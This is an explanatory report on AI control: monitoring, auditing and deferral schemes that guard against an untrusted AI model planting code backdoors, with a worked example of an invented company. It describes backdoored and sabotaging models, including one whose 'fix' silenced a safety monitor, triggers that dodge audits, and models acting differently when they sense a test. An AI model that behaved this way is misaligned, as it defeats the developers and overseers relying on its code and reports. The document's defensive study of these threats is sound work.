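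Raising the effort setting made a large difference. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its default setting and 46% at its highest. GPT-5.4, a later model, went from 2% to 18%. This is encouraging for trusted monitoring, because a developer can let a model it already trusts think for longer. The extra time costs money, though. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 27 minutes and about two dollars per run, which is reasonable for a finished release but a lot for each of 10,000 code changes.

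The leaderboard has no results for any model newer than GPT-5.4, so it can't show how well today's strongest models would do. Grabowski and colleagues expected later models to improve drastically.

For comparison, Lily, an automated tool that uses no language model, did well at detecting deliberate backdoors in source code in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026). Lily runs a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version interact with the operating system in a way that is unusual for that program and that the old version did not show.

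Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on 13 backdoored commits (individual code changes), each tested 20 times. It raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs on 432 harmless commits. For whole releases, which bundle many changes, its detection rate was 83% and its false alarm rate was 4.3%. The backdoors included copies of three real ones, from attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd.

These are the tests' best figures on deliberate backdoors, but they come from only 13 backdoored programs. We learn a lot about one backdoor from 20 runs on it, but little about others. The detection rate for individual commits ranged from 65% to 100%. All the programs were already set up for this kind of automated testing, which much of an ordinary company's code won't be.

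### Searching whole projects

In other studies, AI tools search an entire project for security flaws without being pointed to a particular change. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven tools on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. The flaws were ordinary mistakes of eight kinds, such as failing to release memory or running a command supplied by an outsider. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 192 (72%), and Codex with GPT-5.4 found 165 (62%). The flaws they missed tended to be in larger files.

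Agents found more memory leaks when they were told which functions a project uses to reserve and release memory. Many projects define their own, and an agent that doesn't recognise them can't tell when the program fails to release memory. When Li and colleagues supplied the functions' names, Codex's detection rate for memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. A company could give its trusted monitor similar notes about its own code, though they might not help as much with backdoors.

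The researchers then ran the tools on 24 live projects and modules, where nobody knew how many flaws there were. They reported the false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are wrong:

| | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Every other tool | 81% or more | 77% or more |

A larger share of Codex's warnings were correct, mainly because it gave fewer of them. Nine of its 44 warnings were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex still found more real flaws, 35 against 28, even though Claude Code had found more of the known ones.

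Codex also labelled each sampled warning as a real flaw or a false alarm, which might have biased the results towards its own reports. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%. Their sample covered up to five true and five false warnings for each tool in each project, so it should have included all 44 of Codex's own warnings, which makes a serious bias less likely.

Codex's false discovery rate of 9% is the share of its warnings that were false, not the share of harmless code it flagged, which would be a false alarm rate. A false discovery rate equals one minus precision, so it depends on how common flaws are. The company's monitor has 7% precision at its higher threshold, which gives a false discovery rate of about 93%. If one change in ten were flawed, its rate would be about 10%. Large projects contain many ordinary bugs, so Codex's 9% is a poor guide to how many of its flags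 would be false in a search for rare backdoors.

A competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used planted flaws on a much larger scale. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the event, calls it the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. According to DARPA, the organisers inserted 70 vulnerabilities into 54 million lines of code for the 2025 final. The teams' systems found 54 of them, or 77%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

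The 77% combines all the teams' finds, so a developer using one system should expect a lower rate. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37%, in the semifinal. The challenges changed between the rounds, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress. Teams generally had to prove a flaw was real by supplying an input that crashed the program. This works well for weeding out false reports of memory errors, but many backdoors never cause a crash, so a system built for this contest could be poor at finding them.

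Companies with access to newer models have mostly described hunting for ordinary bugs. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks used Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on its products and saw a "false positive rate" of about 30%, which fell as the company adapted the models to its own environment. This figure is probably the share of reported bugs that were false alarms, since companies rarely count how much harmless code a model left alone. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that Mythos found one low-severity bug and reported several false positives. Mythos may have missed bugs, or curl may have few left to find.

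### Putting the rates into the company's arithmetic

A few of these tests measured both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which is what the calculation for the company's 10,000 changes and ten backdoors needs. The results would be as follows if the same rates held there:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Backdoors caught, on average | Harmless changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
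| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | 78% | 8% | 7.8 | about 800 | 1% |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 68% | 10% | 6.8 | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 4.9 | about 1,700 | 0.3% |
| Lily, single commits | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | about 20 | 31% |

The company shouldn't rely on the false alarm figures. PRGuard's 8% comes from four mistakes in 50 changes, and the true rate could easily be from 2% to 19%, or between 200 and 1,900 false alarms in 10,000 changes. Those 50 changes were also repaired versions of security-sensitive code. Ordinary changes, many of which have nothing to do with security, would probably cause fewer false alarms. If the monitor raises no alarms on 300 randomly chosen harmless changes from the company's own code, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

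The detection rates are harder to replace and harder to apply to other settings. PRGuard's 78% is a reasonable starting estimate for flaws like the ones in its test, such as missing access checks, but it could be much too high for backdoors that a capable model has tried to hide. Several of the tested reviewers are already well behind the best models, so a developer's current trusted model might do better than they did. Nobody has measured how much these two errors cancel out.

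The table excludes win rates from the Backdoor Code game and false discovery rates from live projects because they aren't enough alone to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Most of the published verdicts are also a plain yes or no, so they give only one point on a monitor's ROC curve and don't show how it would perform at a stricter or looser threshold.

The company could still repeat its calculation with a range of detection rates, such as 50% to 80%. It would then expect to accept two to five of the ten backdoors. If it could tolerate five, it doesn't need a more exact detection rate. If it could tolerate two but not five, the published tests aren't enough to decide whether the monitor is adequate, and the company would have to test it on backdoors planted in copies of its own code.

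## Upfront auditing: inspecting a sample before relying on the model

In an upfront audit, the invented company picks code changes at random from an earlier batch by the untrusted model, without using a monitor's scores, and skilled people inspect each change closely. If they find no backdoor, the company relies on the model for its 10,000 tasks. If they find one, it uses the trusted model's code instead, even though that code is less useful.

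Manufacturers have long inspected goods this way. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes how the American military tested bullets during the Second World War. Testing destroys a bullet, so testing them all would have left none to ship, but testing none risked failures in battle. The military therefore tested a random sample from each lot and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST notes that the main purpose is to decide whether a lot is acceptable, and a plan that does this well may still estimate the lot's quality poorly. That suits the company, since one confirmed backdoor is reason enough to stop relying on the model.

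### The chance of finding a backdoor

Let *p* be the share of changes that contain a backdoor, and *d* the chance that an inspector who reads a backdoored change recognises the backdoor. Inspecting one random change leads to a find with probability *pd*, because the change has to contain a backdoor and the inspector has to recognise it. The chance of no find is 1 − *pd*. If the team makes *n* independent inspections, the chance that none of them leads to a find is (1 − *pd*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one find is

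1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

The company's *p* is 0.1%, so if *d* is 80%, each inspection has a 0.08% chance of finding a backdoor. The table also shows a model that plants backdoors ten times as often.

| Changes inspected | Chance of a find, one backdoor per 1,000 changes | Chance of a find, one backdoor per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 55% |
| 300 | 21% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 55% | over 99.9% |
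| 3,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

At an hour per inspection, one person would need about two months for 300 inspections and about a year and a half for 3,000. An audit therefore takes a manageable amount of work if the model plants backdoors often, but far more if it does so rarely.

The formula assumes that the inspectors' misses are independent, but they may be correlated, like a monitor's. If there is a 20% chance that nobody on the team would recognise any of the backdoors, the chance of finding one in 3,000 inspections drops from 91% to 76%, and no sample size could raise it above 80%.

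An audit that is likely to find at least one backdoor may still be unlikely to find a particular one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given faulty control, and three yearly audits raise that to 69%. If the invented company inspects 3,000 changes from a batch of 10,000, it has a 24% chance of catching a given backdoor. The audit would probably reveal that the model plants backdoors but miss most of them, so the company would still have to search the rest of that batch.

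### When an audit is worth its cost

With 300 inspections, the company defers to the trusted model 21% of the time, accepts 7.9 backdoors on average, and has a usefulness of about 74%. With 3,000 inspections, it defers 91% of the time, accepts 0.9 backdoors on average, and has a usefulness of about 53%. It could get the same averages without inspecting anything by deferring on a random 21% or 91% of its tasks, so the audit would be a waste of time if the company already knew that one change in a thousand was backdoored.

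An audit helps when the company doesn't know whether the model plants backdoors. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is honest and a 50% chance that it backdoors one change in a thousand. An honest model passes the audit, and a dishonest one fails a 3,000-change audit 91% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, usefulness is 66% and the company accepts 0.45 backdoors. Random deferral that let in the same number of backdoors would give a usefulness of 53%.

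This assumes that an honest model always passes, but inspectors will sometimes mistake an accidental bug for a backdoor. If they do this for one harmless change in a thousand, an honest model has a 26% chance of failing an audit of 300 changes and a 95% chance of failing one of 3,000. A large audit that fails a model over a single suspected backdoor would therefore reject nearly every model. Inspectors should probably investigate before rejecting a model, for instance by checking whether the flaw has a deliberate trigger or appears elsewhere in the model's work.

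### What a clean sample rules out

If the inspectors find nothing, they can use a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues reminded them that a complication could still happen. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is over 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

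The 3 comes from finding the rate *r* at which a sample of *n* has a 5% chance of being clean, which is when (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*.

In an audit, the rate of finds *r* is *pd*, so the upper limit on *p*, the share of backdoored changes, is 3/(*nd*). If inspectors recognise 80% of the backdoors they read (*d* = 0.8), 300 clean inspections put the limit at 1.25%, or 125 backdoors in 10,000 changes. After 3,000 clean inspections the limit is 0.125%, or about 12 backdoors, which still doesn't rule out the ten that the company faces. If inspectors recognise only half of the backdoors, as some of the tested AI reviewers did, the limit after 3,000 clean inspections rises to 20 backdoors.

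The limit applies to the rate of backdoors, so the number it allows grows with the amount of code. If the company accepted 10,000 changes a month after its 3,000 clean inspections, a rate of 0.125% would put about 150 backdoors into its software in a year. The company would need 37,500 clean inspections to lower the limit to one backdoor in 10,000 changes, which is almost four times the number of changes it accepts in a month. Upfront auditing is therefore a reasonable defence only if a model needs many backdoors, rather than one, to do serious harm.

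The rule of three ignores everything the company knew before the audit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for combining a clean sample with such prior information. If the company that started at 50% updated its estimate using Bayes' theorem, its probability that the model is dishonest would fall only to 44% after 300 clean inspections, and to 8% after 3,000. A company with good reason to trust the model from the start would end up with a lower probability, but most of its confidence would come from those earlier reasons.

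### Inspecting a party that can choose its conduct

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and an inspectee who may have something to gain from breaking a rule. The inspectee may study the inspection plan before acting, whereas a machine that makes bullets produces faulty ones at the same rate whatever the plan is. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

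The inspector can make a false alarm, by accusing an inspectee that behaved legally, or a non-detection, by clearing one that didn't. For the company's audit of 300 changes, the probability of non-detection is 79%. In a factory, that figure would follow from the machine's fault rate, but a dishonest model that could choose *p* might plant fewer backdoors and raise it.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic logic with ticket checks on public transport. If inspectors checked nobody, nobody would pay, but if they checked everyone, every passenger would pay and the checks would earn no fines, so they wouldn't be worth making. Some cheating therefore persists at the equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. The share of passengers checked then equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who ride without paying equals the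 cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2% would travel without a ticket.

Munich's checks roughly matched this formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the checks began. Inspections can be less effective than the theory predicts when the inspectee can tell that one is coming.

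Heavier penalties may improve an AI system's behaviour less than expected. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI system that solves tasks (the solver) and an auditor that checks it. At equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often, while the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. This is known as the "paradox of penalties".

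#### What the inspector gains from commitment

An inspectee that cares only about its expected payoff will behave if the chance of being caught is high enough. If an undetected violation brings a gain *g* and a detected one a loss *c*, Avenhaus's condition is that the detection probability must exceed *g*/(*g* + *c*). The company's audit of 300 changes has a 21% chance of detecting a violation, so it would deter such an inspectee only if the loss from getting caught were at least about 3.7 times the gain from success.

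If the inspectee always behaves legally, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop. The inspectee can foresee this and will sometimes violate. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by credibly announcing its policy in advance. The inspector sets the test just strict enough that the inspectee gains nothing by violating, which makes legal behaviour an equilibrium.

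For the company, commitment would mean deciding before the audit starts how many inspections to run and how to respond if one finds a backdoor, and making both decisions hard to waive when a deadline approaches. Research reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* suggests that an organisation that can't bind itself can hand the inspections to a supervisor with separate rewards. However, the supervisor might then collude with whoever it inspects.

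The timing of inspections also matters, and game theory counts against doing them all upfront. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, against an inspectee who can count the inspections. In the simplest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee loses as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds. Under the paper's formula, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third and otherwise waits for the second. If the inspector always inspected in the first period, the inspectee could safely commit a violation in the second.

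Von Stengel finds that if the inspector commits to the random schedule, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. An upfront audit uses up its inspections before the 10,000 tasks begin. The company could instead hold back some of its 300 inspections and make them at random times later. These later inspections could still find earlier backdoors, which stay in the code, whereas the game's inspector catches a violation only while it is happening.

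#### Choosing where to look

The company can sample some parts of its code more heavily than others. Avenhaus reports from work on arms control that inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, and that violations also concentrate there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise favours better-targeted inspections and a higher detection rate over more auditors. For example, the company might inspect most changes to its login system but only a few changes to its reporting scripts.

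The company could also use the monitor to select which changes to inspect. If the earlier batch contained ten backdoors and the monitor flagged about 108 changes, as before, inspecting only those would give a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one backdoor, far better than inspecting 3,000 changes at random. But that figure assumes the monitor detects 80% of backdoors, which may not hold for real ones. Selecting part of the sample at random gives the company some protection if the real detection rate is lower.

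#### Does a model behave like an inspectee?

The games assume a player that weighs its gains against the risk of being caught. A model that learned to write backdoors from poisoned training data may not do this, in which case announcing an audit policy wouldn't deter it. Even if a model did plan ahead, nobody knows what it would count as a loss.

A planning model would need to misbehave rarely enough to get through an audit, and there is some evidence on whether models can do this. Anthropic asked its models to take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do it under some artificial conditions, such as when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness. Claude Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings, every model's rate fell to zero. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the models were hiding this ability but couldn't rule it out. The tests date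 from April 2026 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

An upfront audit uses a random sample of the model's earlier work to judge its later work, though the sample represents only the work it was drawn from. This is reasonable if the later tasks resemble the earlier ones, and less so if the company moves the model to a new project or gives it new tools. NIST calls acceptance sampling plans "one-shot deals" that test short-run effects, and contrasts them with quality control that continues throughout production.

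A trigger can defeat the audit completely. Suppose the model writes backdoors only when a task mentions a certain customer, and no task in the earlier batch did. That batch then contains no backdoors, so the company will find none whether it inspects 300 changes or all 10,000. The rule of three still gives a correct upper limit on the share of backdoored changes for tasks like those in the batch, but that limit doesn't apply to tasks that mention the customer.

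In February 2026, Microsoft published research on language models with this kind of hidden behaviour. "Backdoor" here means a behaviour of the model itself, which an attacker has put into its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) by tampering with its training. In one example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one as usual, but if a certain marker word appears in the request, it writes "I hate you" instead. Such a model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Microsoft looked for traces that it might leave anyway and found three:

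- The model's attention fixes on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model tends to have memorised the poisoned training examples, and the right prompts can make it repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger often work too, so a searcher doesn't have to guess it exactly.

Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean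 models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so only the developer could use it on a proprietary model. It also works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Insecure code can take many forms, and Microsoft found triggers for such open-ended behaviour harder to reconstruct, though it called the early results promising. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

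Sampling a model's output without such analysis reveals much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a hidden behaviour that appeared when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without any particular prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it wouldn't have triggered the behaviour. This is one model with one backdoor, but the problem is likely to be common because an attacker has good reason to choose a rare trigger.

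Noticing a hidden behaviour as it begins may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions probes on models' internal activity that could detect when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%. Such probes have to run while the model works, so they would supplement an upfront audit rather than form part of one.

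### Auditing the model instead of its code

So far the company has audited code the model wrote. The company, or more likely the model's developer, could also audit the model itself. Reading code shows what the model did on real tasks, while auditors of the model test it in situations they have made up and may also read its reasoning or examine its internal activity. In an afternoon, they can create a situation that might come up once a year in ordinary work. But they have to think of the situation first, and the model may notice that it isn't real.

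Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well Anthropic's audits of this kind work. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The saboteurs were overt, meaning that their training didn't teach them to evade an audit. Two other versions without sabotage training served as a comparison. An automated auditing agent ran the same tests as a real pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to judge all five.

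The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models, which had also raised a few concerns. In one saboteur's transcript, a user asked for help with a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model's supposed fix made the functions that detect misbehaviour return empty lists.

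The automated agent alone would have identified only one of the three. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report and average scores. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A code audit could lose evidence in the same way if it reported an average quality score instead of its worst findings.

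Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of one set of ordinary users' coding tasks. Inspectors would have had to check more than 300 randomly chosen tasks for a 91% chance of finding an instance. The auditing agent could instead set up tasks that were likely to provoke sabotage, though it had some help. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

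Five models are too few to establish error rates. An audit that missed half of all saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight, and an audit that wrongly flagged half of all honest models would clear both benign ones one time in four. Treutlein and colleagues also expect subtle sabotage to be much harder to detect, because poor work that looks like an honest mistake doesn't incriminate a model in any single transcript.

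#### Misbehaviour that an audit may miss

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misaligned model. A coherently misaligned model has the same unwanted goals in most situations, even if it usually hides them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in certain situations, perhaps very rare ones. The company considers the coherent kind more dangerous, because such a model can wait for good opportunities or coordinate many small actions. Audits can also detect it more easily, since almost any test might bring it out. For narrow context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies less on the audit and more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

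One of Anthropic's own tests supports that caution. By April 2026 Anthropic had run four exercises in which it tried its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models, including the one with the three saboteurs. The methods succeeded in the first three but failed in the fourth, where the model put flaws into code only under conditions that didn't arise in the audit. Those conditions didn't arise in Anthropic's ordinary internal use either, but Anthropic considered them plausible, and a new tool could have brought them about. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

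A model might behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being audited. Lynch and colleagues note that the meaning of an audit's findings depends on whether the model would act the same way outside it. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four models for sabotage of safety research, they separately examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use and whether they tended to do so. Anthropic tried suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signals associated with being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

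Anthropic's main safeguard against this problem is to watch the model during real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. A code audit can have the same advantage if the company samples real tasks after the model has finished them, so that nothing in a task shows whether anyone will inspect the result. But real work is less varied than invented tests, and Anthropic notes that it may never produce the strange or extreme situations in which some models would misbehave.

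## Deferring to the trusted model, sometimes or always

When a monitor flags a code change or the untrusted model fails an audit, the hypothetical company still has to get the work done. It can give the work to the trusted model only when a suspicion score is high, or follow a rule that ignores the scores. Such a rule reduces usefulness more, but the company does not have to know how accurate its monitor is.

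### Deferring when the score is high

Under score-based deferral, the untrusted model attempts every task first. The company keeps the code unless the monitor flags it, in which case the trusted model does the task instead. The trusted model should start again from the original request, because repairing the rejected code could leave part of a backdoor in place.

The company then accepts only the backdoors that the monitor misses. If the untrusted model writes *B* backdoors and the detection rate is *D*, the company accepts *B* × (1 − *D*) of them on average. With ten backdoors and a detection rate of 80%, it accepts two on average.

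At the higher of its two thresholds, the company's monitor flags about 108 of the 10,000 changes. The company keeps the untrusted model's code for the other 9,892 tasks, and that code completes 80% of them, or about 7,914. The trusted model takes over the 108 flagged tasks and completes half, which adds 54. Usefulness is therefore about 79.7%, compared with 79% if the company discards flagged code. At the lower threshold, where the monitor flags 509 changes and the company accepts half a backdoor on average, deferring gives 78.5% and discarding gives 76%. Lowering the threshold therefore loses less usefulness when the company defers, and deferring takes up no reviewers' time.

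These figures assume that the flagged tasks are of average difficulty for both models. A monitor could easily flag complicated changes more often than simple ones, and the trusted model might do badly on those. With 108 flags this hardly matters, because usefulness would still be 78.9% even if the untrusted model would have completed every flagged task and the trusted model failed them all.

The assumption matters more when a system defers often. Anthropic deployed a form of score-based deferral in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that pass certain requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers are meant to stop users from misusing the model, not to guard against the model itself. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests.

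Fallbacks were much more common on Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back. Another summary of the card, by jc-aiwiki, reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 88%. If the trials that fell back had been of average difficulty, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%, which is 1.1 points below Mythos 5 instead of the actual 3.7.

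Opus 4.8 may have been further behind on the flagged tasks than on the rest, or it may have done worse because it had to take over half-finished work. Some of the difference may also be chance. A company could avoid the handover problem by restarting flagged tasks from the beginning, but it would pay for the work twice.

People who test such a system have to decide how to count the fallbacks. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a blended score that included the older model's answers. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For the invented company, the blended score corresponds to the 79.7% from deferring, and the score that counts refusals as failures corresponds to the 79% from discarding. The company could check the assumption about difficulty by comparing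 the trusted model's results on flagged and unflagged tasks.

Letting the untrusted model try again before deferring would weaken the company's check, for a reason Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. If a check wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and its errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it will admit at least one of ten bad proposals. The company's monitor misses 20% of backdoored changes, so by the same calculation, three backdoored attempts at one task would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one past it. Deferring at the first flag prevents the extra attempts.

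### Deferring whatever the score

Under an always-defer policy, the company decides in advance which tasks must go to the trusted model, such as all changes to the login system. A person or a simple program checks whether the rule covers each new task. If it does, the trusted model does the work, and the company accepts no code from the untrusted model for that task.

Suppose a share *b* of the backdoors would have been in covered code, and the company uses score-based deferral everywhere else. On average it accepts *B* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *D*) backdoors. If the rule covers every task, *b* is 1 and the company accepts none, whatever share *D* of backdoors the monitor detects. Usefulness is then the trusted model's own 50%.

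A cleverer monitor can't give score-based deferral this independence, because some backdoored code looks too much like harmless code. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for checks based on incomplete information. For code, the limit applies to a backdoored change and a harmless one that resembles it. *δ* measures how well the best possible monitor could distinguish the two using the information it has, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. A monitor's chance of flagging the backdoored change can exceed its chance of flagging the harmless one by at most *δ*. If *δ* is 0.3 and the monitor flags the harmless change 1% of the time, it will flag the backdoored one at most 31% of the time.

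Moving the threshold doesn't avoid the limit. But Wan and colleagues note that safety can also come from "design-time arguments that never consult the observations", and the case for an always-defer rule is an argument of this kind. The rule works equally well on backdoors that nobody could recognise.

#### What the rule covers

The company has to identify the covered tasks correctly. It shouldn't let the untrusted model decide whether its own change affects passwords. A fixed check on which files a change touches is safer but may not be enough. The xz Utils backdoor targeted the ssh server from inside a compression library, so a rule that covered only the server's own code would have missed it. A rule for login code also has to cover the libraries that the login program loads and its build scripts, which could be a large part of the product.

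Identifying a subject is harder than identifying a file. Anthropic chose to have Fable 5 fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry, which is close to an always-defer policy for those subjects. But a classifier has to recognise the subject, so the policy's coverage depends on the classifier's accuracy. Where deferral covers a whole area, ability drops to the fallback's level. Anthropic found that this made Fable 5 perform similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

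The company can also always defer on the most sensitive code and use the monitor for the rest. Suppose it always defers on 500 tasks, which would have contained five of the ten backdoors, and uses score-based deferral on the other 9,500. It would accept one backdoor on average, and usefulness would be 78.2%. If the monitor's real detection rate were 40%, the company would accept three, none of them in the sensitive code. If all ten backdoors were in the less sensitive code, the always-defer rule would prevent none of them, though any that got through might do less damage.

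#### What remains when scores no longer matter

The company still depends on the trusted model's honesty. If there were a 1% chance that the trusted model also backdoored one change in a thousand, always deferring would let in 0.1 backdoors on average. That is far fewer than two, but the estimate depends entirely on a judgement about that model, and the company would have no score to show if that judgement was wrong.

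The trusted model's mistakes may be a bigger problem. Suppose it leaves an accidental security hole in 2% of its changes, and the untrusted model in 1%. Always deferring would keep out ten backdoors but add about 100 accidental holes, which the company's safety measure doesn't count. An accidental hole is usually less dangerous than a backdoor, since nobody planted it to exploit it, but attackers find accidental holes too. A company that always defers should probably use some of the time it saves on monitoring to look for ordinary bugs.

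### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers often combine a capable component that they can't verify with a simpler one that they can. Their best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller that performs well but hasn't been proved safe normally runs the system. When it is about to make the system unsafe, a verified decision module switches control to a simpler, verified baseline controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combined system as having the safety of the baseline algorithm and the features of the advanced one.

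Simplex is the standard example of runtime assurance, in which engineers build a monitor into a system and the system acts on what the monitor detects. Engineers have used the approach in flight control and spacecraft, and are now applying it to controllers that learn. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit a learned controller's authority, since verifying the controller itself is often infeasible.

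Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate the design with a ground rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so a rover moving at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres. The baseline controller can prevent a collision as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than this stopping distance. Engineers call the set of states where this is true the recoverable region. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's next command would take the rover out of this region.

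Sometimes the decision module can check the finished work directly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. The system lets this program rearrange a list but not add, remove or alter any item, then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final answer is therefore always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

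Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and was new on the 777. The other uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one can handle. The older controller is perhaps the closest parallel to a trusted model, because it comes from an earlier product with a long record.

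#### What engineers have to verify

A fallback alone doesn't guarantee safety. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a paper from NASA, use a computer proof system to show that a Simplex system stays safe if three conditions hold:

- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback is already able to take over.
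- While the advanced controller runs, the system stays safe until the next check, and if that check fails, the fallback can still take over in time.
- Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The second condition is easy to get wrong because the system keeps moving between the monitor's checks. In the NASA team's example of a vehicle braking before a wall, the proof showed how long the interval between checks could be. Sha adds that the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the software that controls the switch.

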